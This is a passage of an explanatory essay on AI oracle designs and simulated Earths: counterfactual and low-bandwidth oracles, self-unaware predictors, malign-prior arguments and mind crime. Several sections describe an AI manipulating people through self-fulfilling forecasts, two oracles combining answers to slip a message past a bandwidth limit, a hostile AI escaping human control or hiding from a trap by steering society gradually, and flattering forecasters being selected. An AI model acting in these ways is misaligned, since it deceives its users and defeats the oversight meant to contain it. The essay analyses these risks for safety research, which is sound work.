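The error would be larger for a weaker bank. Suppose the chance of a run were 0.3 + 0.7*p², where p is the published forecast. The oracle would forecast 30%, but publishing that would raise the chance to 36%. The lowest forecast that stayed correct after publication would be 43%.

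Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this loss of accuracy with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, a published prediction of 6 produced a profit of 7.8, and only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true. As the network trained, its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

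The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only from erasures. If 1% of answers were hidden, it would take about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people still test the treatment when the answer is hidden. Similarly, the health agency would sometimes have to release its mosquitoes without seeing the forecast, then wait ten years to score it. The design is much better suited to short-term questions, such as next week's share prices.

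People must also not ask again when an answer is hidden. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first one's hidden answer no longer describes a world without a forecast. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers would be hidden too. Armstrong replied that this would base every answer on an extremely unlikely world full of frustrated users. If one answer in 1,000 were hidden, the chance of three in a row being hidden would be one in a billion.

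Two oracles can bring back the original problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its answer but that people will see the other's. If two newspapers each asked such an oracle about the bank, each oracle would forecast *f*(*p*), where *p* is the other's forecast. The forecasts would be consistent if both were 5.3%, but also if both were 100%.

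Another commenter asked whether the design assumes that the AI will "play nice" by caring only about the current question. Armstrong answered that the AI's makers define its reward, so they can limit the reward to one question at a time. That works if the AI pursues that reward, but it is less reassuring if people distrust the AI because they don't know what goals it acquired in training.

If the counterfactual oracle works as intended, a simulated Earth isn't needed to prevent manipulation. A simulation could still reveal effects that nobody thought to ask about. If the question was only about malaria, the oracle might correctly predict the number of malaria deaths without mentioning that the mosquitoes will spread a second disease. The programmers could also hide the forecast from everyone in a simulated world as often as they liked, without waiting ten years for each result. But unlike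 the simulation, the real erasures would give them evidence of whether the predictions are right.

### Limiting the length of the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "low-bandwidth oracle", whose answers people always read. Its makers write a list of permitted answers, leaving out anything that might persuade somebody to release the AI. For example, they might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers.

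This oracle can help with questions that a counterfactual oracle can't easily handle, because people can act on every answer before scoring it. Suppose a funder wants to know which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. The funder could fund the project the oracle chooses and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

The oracle's goal must again concern only the current answer, or it might spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. Two oracles could do the same together. Suppose people consider any message of up to five bits safe but need to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for each half, but this is safe only if they can check and score the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, the two oracles could combine their answers into a message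 that neither could send alone.

Short answers do not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose the newspaper's AI may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether there will be a bank run, and depositors treat these answers as 100% and 0%. "No" would be right 95% of the time, while "yes" would always be right because it would cause the run. An AI rewarded for being right would therefore say "yes". Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anybody hears it. The bank question fails this test because the best answer is "no" if nobody hears it but "yes" if depositors do.

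Adding a simulated Earth could make this design less safe. The oracle is safe because it can tell people very little, but a simulation has to show them a lot to be useful. A minute of ordinary compressed video holds roughly 300 million bits. If an untrusted AI built the simulation, anyone who watched a minute of it would receive far more information from the AI than a five-bit limit allows. If people built the simulation themselves, they could use it to check the short answer without opening a new channel to the AI.

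### Hiding the answer only in the model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a method that uses two models instead of real erasures. A machine-learning system builds the first model from observations of the real world, and the designers make the second by changing part of the first. The AI works out which action would be best in the second model, then takes that action in reality.

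In the oracle's changed model, people always see a blank screen. The oracle chooses the answer that best describes what happens in that world and shows it to people in the real one. It would answer 5% for the bank, like the earlier counterfactual oracle, but real users would always see an answer.

Holtman points out that inaccurate forecasts can be what people want when they ask about future risks. Suppose the oracle predicts that a flood will kill 2,000 people, and the warning leads the authorities to evacuate the town. If nobody dies, the forecast was wrong about the real world, but it gave people the information they needed. An oracle that gained from being right might avoid giving that warning, because the evacuation would make its forecast wrong.

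The system must predict how people would react to a blank screen, which they never see in reality. Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures would provide examples of people seeing one. Holtman suggests learning instead from occasions when people received an answer to a different question, since depositors would learn as little about their bank from a wheat harvest forecast as from a blank screen. This seems reasonable for a routine question, but it is less convincing if depositors have come to expect a forecast every morning, because a blank screen might then alarm them. Holtman's design also has the same problem with second oracles, since people in the model might consult one whenever the first showed them nothing.

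His altered model is already a kind of simulated world with an intervention, so a simulated Earth would not improve the oracle's incentives. It would help only if people could look inside the model to see what depositors did after the screen went blank, and judge whether real depositors would do the same.

### An oracle with no idea of itself

Steven Byrnes suggests a different solution in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, which he presents as preliminary brainstorming. He would build a system that learns to predict data from the internet but whose world model has no concept of "me". It might learn from the news that an AI project was using a certain supercomputer in Mexico without representing that project as itself. Because it wouldn't model its answers as affecting anything, it couldn't choose them for their effects.

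People would ask such a system for predictions, since asking it for advice would make little sense. To find a cure for cancer, they would ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. If the scenario described scientists combining two therapies, people would try the combination themselves.

After the first success, newspapers would be full of stories about the oracle, and it would start to include the machine in Mexico in its predictions. It couldn't model that machine perfectly, because of the regress described earlier, but it could roughly guess the machine's output. If asked about Alzheimer's disease, it might predict that the scientists in Mexico would get a cure from their oracle. Byrnes would therefore specify that the discovery must come from a group with no access to any AI oracle.

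Rubi and Johannes examine such worlds and find them harder to specify than they look. If only this one oracle is missing, people in the imagined world have a strong reason to build another. If no oracle can exist at all, the world may be too different from ours to help with some questions, and developers have no real examples to train the system on. What counts as an oracle is also unclear, since ordinary market forecasts can fulfil themselves too. One alternative is to replace the oracle in the imagined world with a simple program that always gives the same probabilities. In the bank example, if that program always gave 20%, the real oracle would forecast 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2², or 8.8%.

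The main objection in the comments under Byrnes's post was that nobody knows how to build a self-unaware system. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training for accuracy may produce that knowledge even if the designers don't want it. Byrnes had offered the ideal prediction method behind AIXI as an example of a self-unaware system, but he withdrew it because the predictive program that the method selects might have a concept of itself. Rubi and Johannes add that a system might work out its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". Removing this knowledge would require either very good tools for reading the model or very thorough censorship of its training data.

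Several commenters also doubted that a system needs self-knowledge to do harm. One pointed to evolution, which plans nothing yet produces organisms that are very good at surviving. Byrnes argued that a system without foresight may repeat an accident that succeeds but won't work out a long plan for affecting the real world, and asked how such a system could cause a global catastrophe. A critic answered with a hypothetical program that tries to set as many bits of memory as possible to zero. It stumbles on a security flaw that lets it erase other programs' memory, then finds that flooding a network brings back more zeros, and as it keeps searching for more, it eventually produces enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. The critic admitted that the story required a lot of luck.

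Selection among competing systems needs much less luck. Suppose 1,000 forecasting systems are equally accurate, and half of them happen to flatter their customers. If customers keep 90% of the flattering systems each year and 70% of the others, about 174 flattering systems and 14 others will remain after ten years. This would involve no planning or awareness by any of the systems. Governments could produce the same result by keeping the Earth simulators whose answers they liked.

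Byrnes recognised that the oracle might leave out something important, but he did not think this was a serious concern. Its first scenario for curing cancer might end in a plague that wipes out humanity, and its next might also end in such a plague but not mention it. He would ask follow-up questions about the treatment's effects on lifespan and the environment, and trust the replies to be honest, even if imperfect. A detailed simulated Earth would be more useful, because people could look at the patients a year later without needing to think of the right question.

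A simulation based on physical laws would also avoid the problem of self-knowledge more easily than a learned predictor. It would apply the same equations to the atoms in its own computer as to any others, and it would not choose its next step according to what the people watching might do. A simulated Earth that relied on a trained network to predict human behaviour would lose some of this protection, because the network might learn that people were reading its output.

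## Hostile and conscious minds inside the simulation

The people in a simulated Earth can build machines that have a motive to mislead, even though the simulation itself follows physical laws and has no such motive. If the simulation starts in the present and is accurate, its technology companies will keep developing AI, and in some of its histories an AI with its own goals will escape human control.

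Suppose the chance of this is 1% a year (an invented figure). Over ten years the chance is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, so roughly 190 of the health agency's 2,000 worlds would fall to a hostile AI. If the AI killed everybody, those worlds would record no further malaria deaths, and a careless analyst might count them as successes. The agency could fairly easily avoid this by excluding any world with no people left.

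The danger is much greater when people take a message out of the simulation, such as a vaccine design or a computer program. An AI can distort a death count only by changing how many people die, but it can put anything in a message, including instructions for building another copy of itself.

*CCS Counterfactual Civilization Simulation*, a short outline of the plan to copy researchers onto an ancient Earth, lists the risk of someone in the simulation building a dangerous AI as one of the weaknesses of QACI. In QACI, the simulated user spends a day in the modern world answering a question. If the risk were 1% a year, it would be about one in 36,000 for that day. Over a chain of 1,000 rounds it would grow to 2.7% if the rounds were independent, but they aren't, because they all replay the same day. Nearly every round would be safe if no laboratory was close to building a dangerous system that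 morning, but a large share could go wrong if one was about to switch such a system on.

A language model that predicts future documents faces a similar problem without simulating anybody. Suppose people ask it for an AI safety textbook from 2045. The model gives a 10% chance to futures in which humans have solved the problem, and 5% to futures in which a hostile AI has taken over and writes under human names. Suppose also that such a textbook appears in 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, because the AI wants somebody to follow its instructions. The share of predicted textbooks that the AI wrote is then

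(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2) = 2/3

So the author is more likely to be a hostile AI than a human, even though the model assigns a lower probability to a takeover than to no takeover. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever a hostile AI is more likely than humans to write the document that people ask for.

### Keeping a hostile AI out

One precaution is to start the simulation before anybody in it has computers. *Counterfactual Civilization Simulation Version 1.0*, a short outline, takes this furthest, with an ancient Earth where the only people are the founders and their descendants. It predicts that they will become powerful enough to stop any other intelligence from evolving. That would deal with rival species but not with the civilization's own mistakes, such as building a hostile AI. The plan is attractive because it gives the civilization a long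 time, but that also leaves more time for mistakes. If the chance of building a hostile AI were only one in 100,000 each year, the civilization would have a 37% chance of avoiding it for 100,000 years, and about one chance in 22,000 of avoiding it for a million. An early start would also not help the health agency, which needs today's clinics and drug-resistant parasites.

Simulating only the solar system keeps out distant aliens, but not an AI that someone builds on Earth. To prevent that, the programmers could delete every advanced chip from the simulated present. This might make little difference to a two-year question about mosquitoes. Over ten years, though, it could remove AI-designed drugs or an economic upheaval that would affect malaria more than the mosquitoes do.

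A hostile AI could easily pass the check for radio signals. A count of living people would be harder to fake, though an AI that ruled a living population would pass that too. The programmers could also set a trap by giving any hidden AI an easy chance to seize power openly, perhaps through poorly guarded weapons, and discarding every world in which an AI takes that chance. This would catch an impatient AI, but one that suspected a trap could hold back and steer society so gradually that every step looked like a human choice.

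Short runs are the most dependable precaution, because if the risk of a hostile AI appearing during a run is small, halving the run's length roughly halves that risk. But short runs leave little time for research, and they don't help if a hostile AI is in the simulation from the start. An accurate copy of the present would include any hostile AI that was hiding in the real world when the copy was made, possibly even the untrusted system that people were trying to avoid consulting.

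### Minds inside an explanation

*Counterfactual Civilization Simulation Version 1.0* mentions another weakness of QACI, "Solomonoff daemons". These hostile minds would live inside one of the explanations a predictor is considering, instead of on the simulated Earth.

The idea comes from an argument about the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which is the starting point for AIXI's predictions. In a simple form, it looks at every program *p* that prints the observed data *x*, and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length ℓ(*p*):

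*P*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*))

A program ten bits shorter than another gets about 1,000 times the weight. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a short program that simulates a universe for billions of years can outweigh a longer one that finishes in a second.

Paul Christiano, who also worked on the SmartVault problem, argued in a 2016 blog post that this prior could be "malign". Mark Xu explains the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Some very short programs produce whole universes, and intelligent life may evolve in a few of them. Xu guesses that 16 bytes might be enough for the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent beings, and an instruction to read one square of the grid at regular intervals. He considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range.

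These beings could discover that their physics is simple, and so know that anyone elsewhere who used the universal prior was giving weight to a program that simulates them. If they wanted to influence that person's world, they could work out what data the person's predictor was receiving and reproduce it where a short program would read it. Xu gives an example of how we might do this ourselves. One program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could control what that program predicts by moving the iron.

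The beings would copy the data faithfully for a long time, so the predictor would come to rely on the program that contains them. When an important decision arrived, they would send whatever suited them.

An honest explanation doesn't need a second universe, so it would seem to be simpler, but it still needs many bits to describe our universe and then pick out one camera on one planet. The distant beings can increase the weight of their own explanation by concentrating on the cases they care about. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours these beings, and that perhaps one decision in 1,000 is important. Ignoring all the other cases would multiply their explanation's weight in the remaining ones by 10^9 to 10^12, equivalent to shortening its program by about 30 to 40 bits.

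Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) describes the flaw that the beings would exploit. People know that anything making predictions about our universe is also part of it, so they aren't surprised that its data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet. The ideal predictor doesn't start with the assumption that it runs on a computer. Under its assumptions, its data could just as well have come from the inside of a star. A universe whose inhabitants care only about decision makers would explain why the data come from a decision maker, so the predictor gives more weight to the hypothesis that such a universe produced them.

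Wyeth still doubts the attack would succeed. For it to work, the other universe must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing worlds they can never visit. He compares the argument to telling someone that a thinking being must have created them, because they are a thinking being and not a rock, and that they had better do what their creator wants.

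### An honest oracle that gives away a planet

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the universal prior is a distraction. He imagines humans who must either fight a neighbouring alien civilization or accept its territorial demands. They have a superintelligent oracle that always honestly predicts what people will observe. Its reasoning goes as follows:

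1. The humans ask how likely their president is to approve of the result in ten years' time, first if they fight and then if they give in.
2. On the ordinary evidence, the humans would win the war, the aliens' demands are unjust, and the president would be happier with war.
3. But a civilization could cheaply simulate an oracle at a critical moment, with nothing around it except its inputs. There might be millions of such simulations for each real case, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in one.
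4. A likely purpose of such simulations is to influence real oracles that reason in this way.
5. Human values seem unusual compared with those of other possible civilizations, and the aliens' values seem more typical. The simulators therefore probably favour the aliens.
6. Simulators who favour the aliens will show the oracle a satisfied president if it recommends giving in, and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war.
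7. The oracle reports that giving in is more likely to satisfy the president.

Some invented numbers show how completely the simulations can take over. Suppose the president would really approve of war with a probability of 90% and of giving in with a probability of 20%. The oracle believes there is a 99.9% chance that it is in a simulation, and that 60% of simulators favour the aliens while 40% favour the humans. Its forecast for war is

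0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.4 ≈ 40%

and its forecast for giving in is about 60%. The real situation has almost no effect on either number.

Matolcsi mainly argues that the humans asked the wrong question. A mistake in the real world could lose them whole planets, while a mistake in a brief simulation does almost no harm, so they should have asked for probabilities weighted by how much the decision matters. If the real case mattered a million times more than a simulated one, it would count for 99.9% of the weighted total, and the recommendation would switch back to war. This works, but somebody now has to tell the machine what matters to people. Part of the appeal of an oracle was that asking it to answer accurately was supposed to make this unnecessary.

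### What the replies assume

The simplest reply is to give zero prior weight to every explanation in which the predictor is in a simulation, so that it can never believe it is in one. Matolcsi's oracle would then skip steps 3 to 6 and recommend war. For this to work, the designers must be able to set the prior directly and define which explanations count as simulations, and both are hard. In a system that learns from examples, the whole training process determines the prior, and an instruction to ignore simulations is only another input, which the simulators could copy into their simulations. A definition might also fail to cover a replica of our entire region of space that a powerful civilization built out of real matter. And developers often test AI systems in simulations, so a predictor that could never believe it was in one would be wrong about some of its own history.

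Xu discusses two replies that change the prior in other ways. The first is a speed prior, which penalises programs that take a long time to run. It assumes that a program containing a civilization will be slower than honest programs, which seems likely but may not always be true. The second is to choose the version of the prior using very precise historical data, so that distant beings would have to simulate our history in great detail to find out which version to attack. This assumes that the simulation would take them a lot of computation and that they could not share the work.

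The beings' different goals might also cancel out. A reader of Matolcsi's post argued that unknown simulators are as likely to want one thing as its opposite. Matolcsi replied that the simulators would all benefit if people handed power to an AI that worked out what simulators typically want and served those wishes. This seems a fair answer in principle, but it works only if the AI can estimate the values of civilizations it has never observed.

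A more basic objection is that nobody can compute the universal prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) argues that this is a problem for the attackers too, because beings inside a computable universe can't calculate an uncomputable prior. A commenter on the post replied that understanding a method well enough to influence it can take much less computation than running it. But any real predictor would have to use an approximation, and the usual reassurances about approximations are shaky. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two of them are in tension: that different versions of the prior come to agree as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist.

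The most detailed objection is that the beings wouldn't know how to get their message out. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* describes their universe as a calculation on a machine's working tape, while the predictions go to a separate output tape that the inhabitants can't see. If the machine has 80 output instructions and each could be any of three kinds, there are 3^80, or about 10^38, possible arrangements, and nothing in the inhabitants' physics shows which is correct. Christiano replied that they wouldn't need to know, because they could write the same message in many places at once, such as in the highest-energy events in their universe or the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. An honest program also has to locate its camera, and he thinks beings who are trying to be found would be much easier to locate. The exchange ended without agreement, and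 it is hard to see how anyone could settle the question without calculating the lengths of programs that nobody can write.

The malign explanation might become less likely as important decisions pass without interference. If it implies a 50% chance of interference at each one, then after ten decisions without any, its weight relative to the honest explanation would fall by a factor of 1,024. Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, pointed out that simulators could stop each run after interfering and start a new one from a history without interference, which would keep the malign explanation's weight from falling.

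A malign explanation would match every test and fail only when the failure benefited somebody. It would resemble a backdoor hidden in the model by a hostile programmer, except that nobody on Earth would have put it there. In contrast, nobody chooses an ordinary modelling error to produce a particular decision. If a model wrongly assumes that villagers will keep using their bed nets, it will usually be wrong about other villages too, and a trial can expose the mistake.

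The argument is entirely theoretical. Nobody has observed anything like it in an AI system, and several people who take it seriously don't expect it to matter soon. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice. Matolcsi says that building a truthful oracle is hard for more ordinary reasons, and agreed with a commenter that training wouldn't produce an oracle like the one in his story. A review posted under Xu's article, however, argues that the danger extends beyond the universal prior to any predictor that prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to explain, and can reason well enough about which civilizations might be simulating it.

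A simulated Earth that runs on fixed laws would mostly avoid this problem, because it doesn't weigh rival explanations. The problem could return if its makers used a very general predictor to infer the starting state or decide how people behave. It could also affect a goal that refers to a simulation nobody runs. *CCS Counterfactual Civilization Simulation* proposes to find its researchers by searching the output of a universal computer for their marker, and that search might find a copy that someone in another universe made.

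### Sixteen trillion people

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom raised a different worry about detailed simulations, which he called "mind crime". A machine might create vast numbers of conscious simulated people to study human psychology, expose them to various situations, and destroy them once it had learned enough, as laboratories do with rats. The people in a simulated Earth could suffer in the same way even if nobody meant them harm.

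The health agency's plan shows how large the numbers could be. Its 1,000 pairs of worlds contain 2,000 Earths:

2,000 × 8 billion = 16 trillion people

This leaves out everybody born during the ten simulated years. If malaria kills about 600,000 people a year in each world, roughly the real figure today, the runs would include about 12 billion malaria deaths, while the benefit they were meant to measure was 40,000 lives. Even if the chance that simulated people are conscious were only 1%, the expected number of conscious people would be 160 billion, 20 times Earth's present population.

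Whether any of the simulated minds would be conscious depends mainly on whether functionalism is true. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended a version of it with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems implausible that their experience would fade, or vanish at some particular chip, while they kept insisting that nothing had changed. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, says that if a system closely resembles, in function, the brain processes behind consciousness, that is a reason to think it conscious.

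John Searle rejected this view. He argued that a computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything, and a simulation of a brain need not think or feel anything either. Functionalists reply that thinking may be more like arithmetic, since a simulated calculator really does add. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, also conflicts with the view, because it ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. An ordinary computer would therefore have almost no consciousness, however accurately it simulated a brain, while a machine with hardware wired like a brain might have a good deal. If the theory is right, the agency could avoid harming anyone in the simulation by running it on an ordinary computer.

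Saad treats the question as open. He estimates a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, if technological progress doesn't halt in the next century. If such simulations become feasible, he gives a 40% chance that people will run them on a large scale without believing that the minds are conscious. Multiplying the two gives a 24% chance that people will unwittingly create conscious minds in large numbers. These are one philosopher's rough estimates, but a risk of that size would be worth taking seriously even if it affected far fewer than 16 trillion people.

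Another question is whether it would be wrong to stop the simulation. Matolcsi, who thinks he may be in a temporary copy of a larger simulation, isn't troubled that his copy will end, because another version of him will go on with slightly different memories. He compares it to forgetting a party by the next morning. That may be reasonable for a copy that has existed for an hour, but after ten years the simulated people would have lived very different lives from the originals, and the children born in the meantime would have no originals. The agency could save the final state of each world instead of deleting it, so that it could be restarted, but this wouldn't undo the suffering that had already taken place.

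Some simulated lives might be good, and ending a good life early is a different wrong from creating a miserable one. But the agency's worlds have to resemble the real world to be useful, so they would contain about as much war, famine and disease.

### Leaving out the minds

A coarser model could avoid the problem. Many disease models store only the number of infected people in each district, and few if any views of consciousness imply that such a number can feel pain. Saad points out that some uses of a simulation don't depend on whether anyone in it is conscious. For example, a model of nuclear winter can help people prepare for one.

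Bostrom's shortcut of simulating only what people would notice, however, would not spare anyone. It would save computing power by leaving out unnoticed details of things like rocks, but it would still simulate the people.

Leaving out the people makes the simulation somewhat less accurate, though how much depends on the question. Suppose half the villages in a district always use their bed nets, the other half never do, and malaria dies out wherever more than 40% of people use nets. A model that stores only the district average of 50% will predict that malaria disappears everywhere, when it persists in half the villages. The agency can correct this by storing each village's rate of net use, which still doesn't require simulating any minds.

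People's reactions to something new are harder to replace. A table of past bed-net use can't generate the rumour that turns a village against the mosquitoes. The agency could use language-model agents to generate such reactions. Saad considers it unclear whether current machine-learning designs are suitable for consciousness at all, and an agent could give a villager's answers without working internally as the villager's brain does. But the more of a person's reasoning a model has to reproduce to get the right answer, the harder it is to be sure that the model isn't conscious.

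The agency could compromise by simulating only a few people in detail and using summary numbers for everyone else. If each of the 2,000 worlds contained one detailed village of 1,000 people, the number of people simulated in detail would fall from 16 trillion to two million. The agency could ask the real villagers for permission before copying them, and stop each run after a few weeks. It would learn how one village first reacted to the release, but would have to estimate the rest of the ten years from records and field trials.
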